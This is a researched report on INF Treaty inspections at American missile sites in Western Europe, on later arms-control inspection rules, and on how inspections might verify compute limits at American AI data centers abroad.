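The Soviet visit to Woensdrecht in the Netherlands that summer also served as the close-out inspection, because no cruise missiles had arrived there. Woensdrecht was one of five sites the United States closed during the baseline period. The other four were test ranges and former factories in the United States.

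### Why the counts of sites differ

Accounts written within a few years of each other give several different numbers of American sites:

| Number of sites | Where it appears | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| 34 | The treaty's data for November 1987 | It counted some facilities at the same location twice and left out the American elimination sites |
| 31 | The corrected data of mid-1988 | This is the list the inspectors used |
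| 26 | Vinch in May 1988 and the Los Angeles Times in July | Vinch's count has only 14 sites in the United States instead of 19 |
| "Some 32" | Lajoie's talk | He was probably giving a rough figure |
| 21 | One passage in Harahan's history | It has Soviet teams making 31 inspections at 21 sites, which is probably an error, since the same history has them inspecting every site |

The explanation for the figure of 34 is Richter's. Neither newspaper explains which five American sites its count left out.

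None of this affects the number in Western Europe, where Richter, Harahan and Vinch all count twelve.

### How the bases closed

After the baseline period, the United States first closed the European bases where it had installed the fewest missiles. The last close-out inspections continued into the summer of 1991. The table gives the date of each close-out inspection where Harahan records it, and otherwise the period in which the United States declared the site closed.

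| Country | Site | Missiles at the start | Close-out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Netherlands | Woensdrecht | None | Summer 1988 |
| United Kingdom | Molesworth | 18 cruise | 19 January 1989 |
| United Kingdom | Greenham Common | 101 cruise | December 1990 to May 1991 |
| Belgium | Florennes | 20 cruise | 10 March 1989 |
| Belgium | Gosselies | Repair plant | June to December 1990 |
| West Germany | Wüschheim | 62 cruise | June to December 1990 |
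| West Germany | Waldheide-Neckarsulm | Pershing II | June to December 1990 |
| West Germany | Neu-Ulm and Schwäbisch Gmünd | Pershing II | December 1990 to May 1991 |
| West Germany | Weilerbach and Frankfurt-Hausen | Storage and repair sites | December 1990 to May 1991 |
| Italy | Comiso | 108 cruise | December 1990 to May 1991 |

Molesworth and Florennes closed early because the Air Force had only begun to station cruise missiles there. The last missile left Florennes on 13 December 1988, and a Soviet team confirmed the closure three months later. Fer led the American escorts at both bases, according to the Federation of American Scientists.

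The United States then closed no sites between June 1989 and June 1990. Richter explains that the three Pershing II bases stayed active to keep the two sides' deliverable warheads in balance while the Soviet Union scrapped its larger force. Greenham Common, Comiso and Wüschheim, the three big cruise missile bases, also remained open. Their host countries therefore received Soviet inspectors at working missile bases for more than two years.

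Comiso had more missiles than any other base in Western Europe, but its inspections are among the least documented. It must have had at least a baseline inspection in the summer of 1988 and a close-out about three years later. Harahan's account of the closures gives no date for either.

The British record is far more precise. Hamilton listed eight Soviet inspections in five visits up to November 1990:

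- two baseline inspections in the summer of 1988, one at each base
- a short-notice inspection at Molesworth, during a visit from 30 October to 2 November 1988
- the close-out at Molesworth and a short-notice inspection at Greenham Common, during a visit from 18 to 20 January 1989
- a short-notice inspection at Greenham Common in August 1989
- short-notice inspections at both bases in May 1990

The last of these visits took inspectors back to Molesworth 16 months after it had closed.

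### The launchers at Frankfurt-Hausen

West Germany was the only Western host country where Soviet inspectors watched equipment being destroyed. The Americans cut up most of the Pershing II launchers at a US Army maintenance center in Hausen, a district of Frankfurt. They started in October 1988 and destroyed the last one in Europe on 16 April 1991.

Lajoie said the Army cut up the launchers in Germany because flying them home would have tied up large transport aircraft. The Army sold the scrap locally. All the missiles went back to the United States because the Americans did not want to leave their allies with a possible environmental problem. The Army burned off the Pershings' solid fuel at sites in Colorado and Texas.

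### How many inspections took place in Western Europe

Richter counts about 230 Soviet inspections and more than 400 American ones carried out by the end of May 1991. Most of the Soviet inspections were probably in the United States. Only about half of the 230 were baseline, close-out or short-notice inspections. Nearly all the rest must have been visits to watch or confirm eliminations, and three of the four American elimination sites were in the United States.

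The total for Western Europe has to be pieced together, but Soviet teams carried out at least 28 inspections in the five countries by the summer of 1991. This count includes twelve baseline inspections, eleven separate close-outs (one visit to Woensdrecht served as both), and five short-notice inspections in Britain, where there may have been more. It excludes the visits to Hausen and the short-notice inspections outside Britain. Each superpower used its full quota of 60 short-notice inspections in the first three years, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Inspections with Radiation Detection Equipment*, but the history does not break down the Soviet ones by country.

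Germany's armed forces recorded 74 inspections at twelve sites in the country between 1989 and 1998. This total combines Soviet inspections of six American sites in the west with American inspections of six Soviet sites in the former East Germany. Richter, who reports the figure, does not say how many inspections each side carried out. The count also excludes the busy summer of 1988 and the last years of the inspections.

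### Did any host cause trouble?

Richter concludes that "no major problems were recorded" in the short-notice inspections between 1988 and 2001. A host could have obstructed the inspections by objecting to names on the Soviet list, locking up equipment at the airport or delaying a flight, but Richter describes no case of this, and neither does Harahan's account of the visits.

The evidence is good enough to rule out that any host blocked access to a site for long. Soviet teams completed a baseline and a close-out inspection at every site in Western Europe, and they used their full quota of short-notice inspections. If a host had persistently refused entry, at least one of those inspection totals should have been lower.

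Harahan's history also describes disputes elsewhere. In March 1989, Soviet officials at the Votkinsk missile plant refused to let the Americans X-ray three railcars, saying the two sides had not yet agreed that the equipment was ready. Secretary of State James Baker complained to his Soviet counterpart, and both governments sent experts to settle the matter. Harahan would probably have included a comparable confrontation at Brussels airport if one had occurred. Richter dates the Votkinsk incident to 1–9 March, and Soviet inspectors carried out the close-out at Florennes on 10 March, so neither superpower seems to have let the dispute interfere with inspections in Belgium.

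Smaller problems could easily have escaped notice. OSIA's history stops in 1991, and the Defense Department and other agencies reviewed it at length before publication. A Dutch objection to an inspector, for example, would have gone privately to Washington and then to Moscow. Any record of such an objection would most likely be in the host countries' foreign ministry files.

Protests do not appear in these accounts either. Women had camped outside Greenham Common since 1981 to oppose the cruise missiles, but they had little reason to obstruct inspectors who had come to check that the missiles were leaving.

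American officials worried about spying. One of OSIA's three deputy directors was responsible for counterintelligence, and the director of the FBI chose him. According to the Los Angeles Times, the officials' most specific fear was that the inspectors living beside the plant at Magna, Utah, might build a listening device from parts bought at a local electronics shop. A team that spent a day at Florennes with an escort had far less opportunity to spy.

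American and British officials may have treated inspectors' luggage differently. Lajoie said that customs officers in Washington and San Francisco routinely examined everything the Soviet inspectors brought. In Britain, David Mellor had told Parliament that officials would have no power to search them.

**Costs.** OSIA first expected to need up to 400 people and more than $120 million a year for its work worldwide. Leasing aircraft would have cost over $50 million a year, which OSIA's planners thought excessive, so the Air Force provided the flights. Richter writes that the hosts carried "considerable burdens", but gives no figures. The visits were probably a small part of the expense. Britain received five in more than two years, but its officials had to be ready to answer a message every night.

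### Were the sceptics of 1988 right?

Some American arms control specialists supported the treaty but doubted that inspections would help much. In January 1988, Thomas Halsted, a former public affairs director at the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, called the inspections "oversold" in *To Catch a Treaty Cheater* and suggested that they could be the treaty's major weakness.

He worried most about the short-notice inspections. He expected Washington to demand one when satellites or electronic eavesdropping gave it reason for suspicion. If the inspectors then found nothing, American officials might conclude that the Soviets had hidden the evidence. Inspections would reassure people who already believed Moscow was complying but could make everyone else more suspicious.

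This didn't happen in the first three years, largely because the superpowers didn't use the inspections as Halsted had imagined. Both used up their quotas, so inspections became routine and weren't taken as accusations. When a Soviet team arrived at Greenham Common in August 1989, its visit didn't imply that Moscow suspected a hidden missile there.

Inspectors went only to listed sites. Lajoie said that he could tell with great certainty what was happening at those sites, but that satellites and other national intelligence remained "by far the more crucial capability" for the rest of the Soviet Union. Inspectors could also miss missiles in East Germany, where the country's own army had 24 SS-23s, a type that the treaty required the Soviet Union to destroy. American inspectors could visit the Soviet bases there, but the inspections did not cover East German missiles.

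Halsted also argued, more convincingly, that neither side had much reason to cheat, because each would still have more than 10,000 strategic nuclear weapons and the Soviet Union could openly build SS-25s capable of hitting the SS-20's targets. If he was right, the clean record at the bases is weak evidence of whether the inspections would have caught or deterred a determined cheat. The United States had especially little reason to hide missiles in Western Europe, where it would have had to deceive the host government or make it an accomplice.

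Inspections let the Soviet Union count what was inside the shelters at Comiso or Greenham Common while those bases were active. The count was useful even if the United States never meant to cheat, because the Soviet Union was destroying more than twice as many missiles and wanted to know that the United States was keeping to the schedule.

### New countries on both sides

After Germany unified on 3 October 1990, German officials escorted Soviet teams to American sites in the west and American teams to Soviet sites in the east. Most of the 74 inspections in the German count took place between the summer of 1989 and May 1991, and visits became much less frequent after that.

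From the summer of 1991, once the last close-outs were over, the only inspections left in Western Europe were short-notice visits to closed sites. American teams still had strong reasons to visit the former Soviet Union, because Moscow had turned some SS-20 bases into bases for the similar-looking SS-25, whereas the United States had converted none of its sites for other missiles. In Germany, eleven of the twelve former sites passed to civilian use but remained open to inspection. Lajoie noted that a former Soviet base in Czechoslovakia was reportedly going to become a sanatorium, and that his inspectors could return to it at any time until the inspections ended.

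The Soviet Union broke up in December 1991, leaving the hosts with promises made to a state that no longer existed. Six of its successors had inspectable sites. Turkmenistan and Uzbekistan, with one site each, took no part in later inspections. Russia, Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine divided the inspections at American sites among themselves. The three Baltic states did not become parties, although some of the old Soviet sites were in their territory.

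The former republics agreed to continue the inspections, but Richter dates the formal agreement between the United States and the four active successors to November 1994, almost three years after the breakup. He does not mention any new notes between those countries and the Western hosts. The hosts appear to have carried on without them, and their officials continued to escort inspectors until 2001. All five had wanted the missiles gone, and admitting the new teams was easier than renegotiating, although a host could have argued that it had promised entry only to Soviet inspectors, not Ukrainian ones.

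In a British defense file, *Pages 11-13 from DEFE 70-2838*, an official reports that the United States has received notice of another inspection by the former Soviet side. The team would land at RAF Alconbury and might visit Greenham Common, Molesworth or both. The same papers discuss pressing Ukraine to ratify a later arms treaty and join the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, so they date from between 1992 and 1994.

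Judging by the file, Britain had moved its point of entry from Greenham Common to Alconbury, an airfield near Molesworth, probably because the Americans were leaving Greenham Common. Under the procedure, the host official still knew which airport the inspectors would use but not which base they would visit. He was sending a similar note to the prime minister, so the visits still got attention at the top of the British government after the missiles had gone.

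The right to inspect ended on 31 May 2001, and the hosts' agreements expired with it. The treaty remained in force, but its parties could now check on one another only with satellites and other national means. When the inspections ended, the parties received an illustrated book showing what had become of the former missile sites in Germany.

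## How did later arms control handle private premises and new host countries?

Soviet inspectors in Western Europe nearly always visited land that the American armed forces controlled, so they rarely had to deal with a private owner. The clear exception was a cruise missile repair facility at a Belgian aircraft factory. Private ownership became a bigger problem after 1990, when a new European treaty let inspectors ask to see warehouses and factories that no government owned. Later, Russia complained about American launchers in Romania and Poland, which had never agreed to let Russia inspect them.

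### The repair facility at Gosselies

The United States used SABCA's plant at Gosselies, near Charleroi, to repair its ground-launched cruise missiles. SABCA was a Belgian aerospace company whose main shareholders were two foreign aircraft makers, Dassault of France and Fokker of the Netherlands. The treaty's inventory, published by the Federation of American Scientists, shows 16 missiles in launch canisters and no launchers at the plant in November 1987. The operating base at Florennes had only four more missiles.

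The United States controlled the facility, as the government had told the Belgian Chamber of Representatives, but it is less clear who repaired the missiles. SABCA's staff may have done the work under contract, or American technicians may have used space in the plant. The contract between SABCA and the Americans would show which.

Either way, the site was open to inspection. The Federation of American Scientists' copy of the treaty data defines a missile repair facility as a place for repairing or maintaining missiles, apart from the routine work done at an operating base. The US Department of Defense's copy of the Basing Country Agreement defines an inspection site as an "area, facility, or location" in a host country. Neither definition mentions ownership. But the treaty's site diagrams set boundaries, so the inspectors could probably see only the part of the plant that the Americans used.

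The inspectors entered Gosselies under the same agreements as Florennes. Foreign minister Leo Tindemans told a Senate committee that Belgium needed a law because of the inspectors' immunities, according to the Belgian Senate's *Ontwerp van wet houdende goedkeuring van volgende internationale Akten* (1988). He did not ask for a power to enter factories. The Americans' arrangement with SABCA presumably gave them the right to bring visitors into their part of the plant.

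Tindemans also explained how Belgium would handle a visit to either site. The Soviet team would land at Brussels airport and use the terminal of Abelag, a private aviation company. Three Belgian officials, from the foreign, defense and justice ministries, would meet the inspectors alongside the American escorts. The team could spend at most 37 hours at the site, including the briefing, a full extension and the final report.

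When the foreign ministry learned of a visit, it would alert the officials responsible for defense, state security, the crisis center, the airport and customs. Tindemans did not include SABCA among those to be alerted, so the company probably learned of visits from the Americans.

Inspections under the treaty began on 1 July 1988, but Belgium's parliament was still considering the bill on 7 July, the date of the committee's report. Any gap in the inspectors' immunity therefore lasted at least the first week.

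Gosselies stayed active for more than a year after Florennes closed, probably because the three large cruise missile bases in Britain, Italy and West Germany still needed somewhere to send missiles for repair. The Federation of American Scientists' history of the closures doesn't mention any trouble with the company.

Access would have been harder to arrange in the 1990s. Short-notice visits could continue, but the Americans had no more cruise missiles to repair there. If they had given up their space, SABCA controlled entry to it. Washington still had to give Moscow access, and Belgium still had to help, but neither government could necessarily let inspectors in without SABCA's cooperation.

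If SABCA had refused, Belgium would probably have had to argue that the agreements bound the company as part of Belgian law. The Council of State's demand that Belgium publish Article XI of the INF Treaty therefore had some practical importance, since SABCA was one of the few Belgian companies the article could directly affect. A refusal was unlikely, though, because SABCA did a lot of work for the Belgian air force and had little to gain from a quarrel with the government.

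### Private plants in the United States

The superpowers settled access to American factories late in the talks. According to the Los Angeles Times' *San Diego Plant Apparently Included* (1987), the United States offered to open a ballistic missile plant and a plant that made cruise missile launchers in return for access to comparable Soviet plants. Soviet officials accepted in the last minutes of a negotiating session in November 1987. A senior American official said the Soviets had expected Washington to back down rather than let their inspectors into American plants.

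Even so, the treaty opened few private production lines. The table compares Gosselies with three American plants in the treaty's inventory.

| Plant | Company that ran it | Work covered by the treaty | Soviet access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gosselies, Belgium | SABCA, with the missile facility under American control | Cruise missile repair | Baseline, short-notice and close-out visits |
| Hercules Plant #1, Magna, Utah | Hercules | Pershing II rocket stages | Up to 30 inspectors living nearby and watching the exits |
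| Air Force Plant 19, San Diego | General Dynamics | Cruise missile launchers | Baseline and short-notice visits |
| Kearny Mesa, San Diego | General Dynamics | Cruise missiles | None |

At Magna the inspectors worked mainly at the edge of the plant. Harahan writes that they could watch the entrances around the clock and patrol the perimeter. Lifflander (2012) writes in *How 2 Cold War Foes Implemented the INF Treaty* that they checked every departing vehicle that was long enough to hold a banned missile. They could therefore check what left the factory without walking through its production halls. This arrangement protected Hercules's other work, but it required a permanent Soviet presence in Utah.

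Soviet inspectors visited Plant 19 but were not stationed there. A ten-man team arrived in July 1988 to check that the plant no longer made the banned launchers, the Los Angeles Times' *Soviets Snap-Check Defense Plant* reported. The same company was still building sea-launched cruise missiles at Kearny Mesa, which the treaty allowed, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviets at Convair Plant Are Given Red Carpet Treatment*. The exemption for missile factories kept inspectors away from that production line.

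Access was easier to arrange in the United States than it could have been at Gosselies because only one government was involved. The Air Force owned Plant 19, and General Dynamics operated it. Hercules owned its plant but depended heavily on government orders for rocket motors, so Washington could probably settle most questions by agreement with the company. If Hercules had refused, the government could have relied on its contracts and American courts, though a judge might have had to decide whether the inspections were unreasonable searches under the Constitution. In Belgium, Washington would have had to ask the Belgian government to press the company.

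### The CFE treaty brought the hosts in

The Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe (CFE) limited tanks, armored combat vehicles, artillery, combat aircraft and attack helicopters between the Atlantic and the Urals. All 16 NATO members and six members of the Warsaw Pact, the Soviet-led alliance, signed it in Paris on 19 November 1990. The five Western countries that had admitted Soviet inspectors without being parties to the INF Treaty were full parties to CFE, so they had to declare their own forces and could send their own inspectors.

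Under Article XIV of the CFE treaty, every party had the right to inspect and the duty to accept inspections, so a host no longer needed a separate agreement with Washington and an exchange of notes with Moscow. If Belgium had turned away a Soviet team, it would have broken a direct promise to the Soviet Union. It could also have defended itself in the treaty's Joint Consultative Group, where every party had a seat, whereas only Washington and Moscow had seats on the INF Treaty's commission.

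Foreign forces still needed a special rule. The treaty's inspection protocol called the country that sent forces abroad the "stationing" state and the country that received them the "host" state. Suppose a Soviet team wanted to inspect a depot in Germany:

1. If the depot held only American tanks, Germany had to let the team into the country, but the United States took over the rights and duties of the inspected state inside the depot.
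2. If German and American units shared the depot, each country answered for its own equipment.

This kept much of the division of labor that Belgium had wanted in 1988, but the host now had a direct stake in the results. It had its own limits to meet and could check the other side itself. British inspectors could count Soviet tanks, which addressed Lord Kennet's complaint about relying on Washington's account.

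Article IV also barred any party from stationing conventional forces in another party's territory without its agreement. Russian forces remained in Georgia and Moldova despite those governments' objections, and NATO members refused to ratify an updated version of the treaty while the dispute continued. Russia suspended its participation in 2007 and withdrew in 2023. Making every host a party strengthened the hosts' legal position but also exposed the treaty to many more disputes.

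### Inspections at undeclared sites

Most CFE inspections took place at declared sites, such as barracks, air bases and depots, where a party could refuse entry only in very limited circumstances. The treaty also allowed challenge inspections, which the INF Treaty had not. An inspecting country could pick an area of up to 65 square kilometers and ask to search it for undeclared equipment.

Lists of declared sites are of little use if a government can move its weapons elsewhere. In the British debate on the treaty, Donald Anderson, speaking for Labour, said that the Soviet Union had moved 57,000 items of equipment out of the treaty's area in the months before it signed (Hansard, 1991). Challenge inspections didn't extend beyond the Urals, but they could deter a government from hiding tanks in a warehouse inside the area.

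The inspected country could refuse a challenge inspection, but it then had to give all reasonable assurance that the area held no equipment limited by the treaty. This right of refusal made the inspections less intrusive than they first appear, and it probably made them acceptable to governments with secret sites.

### Why Britain needed a second act

The 1988 Act protected inspectors from British courts and police, but it gave them no right to enter anyone's property. They didn't need that right for INF inspections, because the two British sites were military bases, and they didn't need it for most CFE inspections either. Mark Lennox-Boyd, the Foreign Office minister, told the Commons in July 1991 that the government owned or controlled all the declared sites in Britain and could open them without legislation. Allied forces stationed in Britain would also have to accept inspections.

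In a challenge inspection, however, a Soviet team might ask to see a defense contractor's warehouse. Under British law, signing a treaty did not allow ministers to send foreign officers into a private building against the owner's wishes. They needed a statute, and Lennox-Boyd said Britain could not ratify the CFE treaty without one.

The Arms Control and Disarmament (Inspections) Act 1991 filled the gap by letting the secretary of state authorize a challenge inspection. The authorization gave the team a right of entry within the chosen area, and anyone who willfully obstructed the inspectors committed an offense. Harry Cohen, a Labour member, wanted the act to make misleading them an offense too.

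Lennox-Boyd, the minister, said that the treaty's time limits left owners no chance to argue in court before the inspectors arrived. Anderson asked whether a company would be compensated if an inspection stopped its production. The minister said no, because businesses received nothing for safety or public health inspections either, and paying for treaty inspections would set an unfortunate precedent. He expected about ten challenge inspections a year in Britain and its European territories, each lasting no more than 48 hours.

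His comparison is only partly convincing. A safety inspector works for the British state and protects the factory's own workers, whereas a Soviet officer might report to a rival manufacturer's government. Anderson had also asked what would prevent industrial espionage. Lennox-Boyd replied that inspectors needed to know only whether a tank or aircraft was present. The hosts could cover sensitive parts, and companies would have to protect their own commercial secrets.

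Members also asked about inspections of secret government sites. George Robertson raised GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency. Lennox-Boyd replied that the bill said the secretary of state "may" authorize an inspection, which left the secretary a choice. Bob Cryer, another Labour member, asked whether "may" meant "must", given Britain's treaty obligations, and raised Menwith Hill, an intelligence station in Yorkshire where many Americans worked. The minister answered that the treaty let Britain protect information on national security grounds, according to Hansard. He did not say whether he would let a team into either site.

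The Chemical Weapons Convention, a 1993 treaty, opened private chemical plants to international inspectors. Under a 1998 American law, the government must seek a warrant if a company refuses to let them in. This gives owners more protection than Britain gave them in 1991, but it may delay inspections.

The convention also has a rule for a host country that hasn't joined it. A member with facilities there must take "all necessary measures" to get the host to accept inspectors. If the host still refuses, the member has to show that it tried. The INF Treaty made no such allowance for the United States.

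### Romania and Poland had promised nothing

Russia's complaint about Romania and Poland concerned Aegis Ashore, a land-based version of the missile-defense system on American warships. The United States declared a site at Deveselu, in Romania, operational in 2016 and was still building one at Redzikowo, in Poland, in early 2022. Both sites use a version of the Mk 41 launcher. On ships, the Mk 41 can fire Tomahawk cruise missiles as well as interceptors, so Russia argued that the launchers on land violated the INF Treaty.

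Washington replied that the sites lacked the software and equipment needed to fire Tomahawks. This became harder to argue in August 2019, when the United States test-fired a ground-launched cruise missile from an Mk 41 launcher about two weeks after the treaty ended. American officials said the test launcher differed from those in Europe.

Nobody could settle the argument with an INF inspection, because the right to inspect had expired in 2001, 15 years before the Romanian site became operational. If Russia was right that the treaty covered the launchers, Romania would have met its definition of a basing country, which had no cutoff date. But Romania had never signed a basing-country agreement or exchanged notes with Moscow about inspections.

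The United States had faced the question of host consent under an earlier plan to put interceptors in Poland and a radar in the Czech Republic. In October 2007 the US defense secretary, Robert Gates, suggested that Russian officials might be present at the sites, but said the Polish and Czech governments would have to agree. Many Czechs disliked the idea of Russian officers returning to a country that Soviet troops had occupied until 1991. Russia then complained that the written American offer was weaker than the one it had heard in person. President Barack Obama cancelled the plan in 2009, before anyone had worked out the terms.

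In October 2020, President Vladimir Putin proposed mutual inspections. Russia would inspect the Aegis Ashore launchers in Europe, and the other side would inspect Russian bases in Kaliningrad to confirm that they held none of the 9M729 missiles that Washington said had violated the INF Treaty.

In January 2022, as Russian troops gathered around Ukraine, the United States replied in writing to Russian security demands. In the reply, which the Spanish newspaper *El País* published on 2 February, it said it was ready to discuss a way to confirm that there were no Tomahawks at the sites in Romania and Poland. In return, it wanted similar access to two Russian missile bases of its choice. It said it would have to consult its allies, particularly Romania and Poland.

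Consulting host countries falls well short of getting their consent. Washington had the hosts' agreement before it signed the INF Treaty in 1987, but in 2022 it offered to discuss access that it did not yet have the power to grant. That was reasonable for an opening offer, though the two hosts would still have had to decide which Russians could enter, what immunity they would have and which parts of the sites they could see.

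The offer also addressed only part of Russia's complaint. A visit could have shown that a launcher held no Tomahawks that day, but Russia objected that the launcher was capable of firing them. Inspectors would have needed to examine its electronics and software to judge that. Romania, Poland and the US Navy might have found such an inspection harder to accept.

Russia answered on 17 February that it was willing to discuss arms control but wanted its proposals treated as a package that included its demand that NATO stop expanding. It invaded Ukraine a week later, and Washington suspended its arms control dialogue with Moscow. No visit took place, and Romania and Poland never had to negotiate the terms of one.

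## Who controls American AI clusters abroad, and who has proposed inspecting them?

Romania and Poland knew whose launchers were on their soil, but it can be hard to establish who controls an AI cluster. One company may own the building, another the chips, and a third may rent the chips to train a model. Foreign inspectors would therefore probably need the cooperation of several companies as well as the host government's permission.

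### How much American capacity is abroad

No public data set gives the total computing capacity that American companies own outside the United States. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the growth of AI, publishes the closest data, but it counts chips by location and by owner separately.

According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, 72% of the world's AI computing capacity since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, which leaves about 18% for all other countries combined. Five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) held 71% of the world's capacity at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024.

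Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* notes that the American cloud giants fairly commonly build data centers abroad, but it doesn't track how many of their chips are there. Other companies also own some of the chips in the United States, so the two similar percentages don't mean that the five companies keep all of theirs at home.

By these figures, American companies' foreign clusters can't hold much more than roughly 18% of the world total, unless the companies keep many chips in China. Researchers usually measure capacity in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips that could do the same amount of calculation. Epoch AI's median estimate is that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, roughly a third of the country's total, which would have been about 2 million. If those 2 million were a tenth of the world's capacity, all the countries outside China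 and the United States had around 3.6 million between them. American companies could own most of that or much less, and the total has grown since.

Figures for China are especially uncertain. Federal Reserve staff (2026), using Epoch's data on individual clusters, treat the Chinese totals as lower bounds because so little is known about the country's computing infrastructure.

Data on host countries are even patchier. Epoch AI also keeps a directory of large AI data centers, which listed 99 sites in November 2026. Most are in the United States, and the only two foreign sites named in its overview are in the Malaysian state of Johor. The directory covers less than half of the world's capacity, so a country's absence from it is only weak evidence that the country has no large sites. But *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) also found that Britain and Germany, both former basing countries, now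 play marginal roles in AI supercomputing. An inspection agreement drawn up today would probably need permission from Malaysia and the United Arab Emirates more urgently than from most of the governments that admitted Soviet inspectors.

### Who controls what at three sites

Control of a cluster has at least six layers: the land and building, the electricity, the chips, the cloud service that runs them, the customer that uses them, and the governments with power over any of these. Control is divided very differently at the three sites below.

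| Layer | Stargate UAE, Abu Dhabi | Google, Eemshaven, Netherlands | DayOne Nusajaya, Johor, Malaysia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Land and building | G42, a company backed by the UAE government | Google | DayOne |
| Electricity | Presumably Emirati suppliers | Dutch grid | Malaysian grid |
| Chips | Probably G42 | Google | Unclear |
| Cloud operator | Oracle and OpenAI, under the 2025 plan | Google | Unclear |
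| User | OpenAI | Google and its cloud customers | Unclear |
| Governments | UAE, and the US through export licenses | Netherlands and EU, and the US through its power over Google | Malaysia, and the US through export rules on chips |

Stargate UAE is the clearest case of a cluster with an American user but no American owner. President Donald Trump brokered the deal behind it in May 2025. According to Gulf Today's *UAE to build the world's largest set of AI data centres* (2025), G42 is building the cluster with OpenAI, Oracle, Nvidia, Cisco and Japan's SoftBank. It is the first part of a 26-square-kilometer site that could eventually host five times the cluster's capacity.

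Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate UAE* still listed the cluster as under construction on 23 November 2026. Epoch AI expects it to have 1,000 megawatts of power for its computers by early 2028, with about 2 million H100-equivalents of capacity, at a cost of $37.9 billion. Epoch AI thinks that G42 probably owns the chips and that OpenAI will use them. If so, the cluster is only partly American, because the United States could tell OpenAI what it may train there, but the machines would belong to an Emirati company and be on Emirati land.

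Washington also has some control over the site because American chips need export licenses to go there. Reported agreements would let G42, Oracle or both buy 100,000 of Nvidia's best chips a year. Two years of purchases at that rate would reach Epoch's projected capacity only if each chip had the computing power of about ten H100s. An inspector would therefore have to record the type of every chip as well as the total number, since a hall could comply with a license that limits the number of chips and still exceed a treaty limit on computing power.

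At Eemshaven, on the north coast of the Netherlands, Google owns the building, runs the cloud service and designs the AI chips, called TPUs. It rents out TPUs from its Dutch cloud region but doesn't publish how many it has there. The site is the closest equivalent to an American missile base in a former basing country, because one American organization controls most of the layers.

Even there, Google may not know exactly what its customers are doing. Epoch AI says Google divides its computing capacity among its AI laboratory, its other products and outside customers. Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, gets most of its capacity from Amazon and Google. Inspectors who wanted to know about a training run might have to ask a customer with no staff in the Netherlands.

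DayOne Nusajaya is harder to classify. DayOne is a Singapore-based company that began as the international arm of GDS, a Chinese data-center operator. An earlier edition of Epoch AI's directory put the site at 473 megawatts and ranked it fifth in the world. Epoch's overview lists it under DayOne's name but doesn't identify who owns or uses the chips. A treaty covering "American clusters" might include Nusajaya if an American cloud company rented space there, but not if a Chinese company did.

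Britain might have provided a better example from a former basing country, but *Stargate UK fails due to electricity costs?* (Wolfenstein, 2026) reported in April that OpenAI had halted its British Stargate project and was turning to Norway. The article is on an industry marketing site, so it is weak evidence that electricity costs were the reason.

Owners and users often differ inside the United States too. SpaceXAI owns the Colossus 1 data center, but Epoch AI lists Anthropic as its user. Outside investors may own part of a site, and a lender may hold it as collateral. Chinese companies can also rent computing capacity outside China, so an American-owned cluster in a third country could be training a Chinese model when Chinese inspectors visit.

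### What an inspector would need to check

No single party at a divided site has all the information. The owner of the chips knows how many it bought, the cloud operator knows which customer used them and for how long, and often only the customer knows what it trained.

Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a RAND working paper, break the job into four checks:

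1. The declared models and their outputs came from the chips, data and code that the developer says it used.
2. The declared models have the properties the agreement requires, such as acceptable results on a safety test.
3. The known data centers did no large-scale work beyond what their operators declared.
4. Nobody has a hidden data center, or a scattered collection of chips, large enough to break the rules.

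Some of this work can be done without inspectors on site. Satellites can spot large buildings and cooling equipment, and Epoch uses such images to estimate capacity. Intelligence agencies can look for hidden clusters, and employees can report violations from anywhere. But outside observers can't reliably tell what the chips are calculating.

| Item to check | Possible method | Presence on site |
|---|---|---|
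| Number and type of chips | Inspect the racks and compare serial numbers with sales records | Needed for a reliable count |
| Whether the chips train models or serve users | Monitor traffic between chips, power use or logs kept by the chips | Needed to install and check the devices |
| Size of a training run | Combine the chip records with a rerun of selected parts | Needed at first, and again if someone may have tampered with the devices |
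| Properties of a declared model | Run agreed tests on it | Not always needed |
| Hidden clusters | Intelligence, whistleblowers and interviews | Needed once there is a suspected site |

The size of a training run is the least familiar item. Developers measure it in floating-point operations (FLOP), the basic arithmetic steps a chip performs. If power meters suggested that a cluster had performed 10<sup>26</sup> operations in three months, and its customers declared training runs totaling 7 × 10<sup>25</sup>, the inspectors would have to find out what the other 3 × 10<sup>25</sup> were for. They might have been for ordinary use by the public or for training an undeclared model.

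They would also have to test whether the declared runs were real. One method is to repeat small parts of a run on a separate group of chips that both sides have secured, and see whether the results match. If those chips were outside the host country, customers' data might have to cross a border, and the host's privacy law could matter as much as the treaty.

Baker and colleagues describe six largely independent "layers" of verification. One uses security features inside the chips. Two use devices attached to the chips, one with network taps and the other with sensors for things like power. The other three rely on whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence. Baker and colleagues are optimistic about the eventual result because they can outline a plausible answer to every problem they found. But they also warn that a determined cheat could probably get around the technical layers until much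 more research has been done. Whistleblower programs and interviews could start sooner, although their value depends on how many people know about a violation and how well those people lie.

The equipment itself creates a problem of trust. A network tap captures data moving between chips, which may include a company's most valuable models. Google would want to know that a Chinese-approved device at Eemshaven wasn't copying them, and China would want to know that Google hadn't made the device give false readings. The Dutch government might reasonably want to examine the device too.

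### How far the proposals reach into third countries

The most demanding proposal is the draft by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. The institute believes that AI much smarter than people would probably cause human extinction if companies built it with anything like current methods. Under the draft, the United States and China would lead a coalition and be the first members of its governing council.

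Under the draft, coalition authorities would have to approve and monitor new training runs between 10<sup>22</sup> and 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, and larger runs would be illegal. Training DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from 2025, took about four times as much compute as the upper limit. No one could keep more than 16 H100-equivalents, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside a monitored facility. Inspectors would at first have ongoing physical access to the chips in those facilities.

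The drafters want inspectors there all the time because AI chips can do a lot of computation quickly. An H100 running at half its top 8-bit speed does about 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second.

- Sixteen of them would need about two years to reach the upper limit.
- One percent of Stargate UAE's projected capacity would need about 14 hours.

Someone at the Abu Dhabi site could therefore finish an illegal run between Monday's inspection and Wednesday's.

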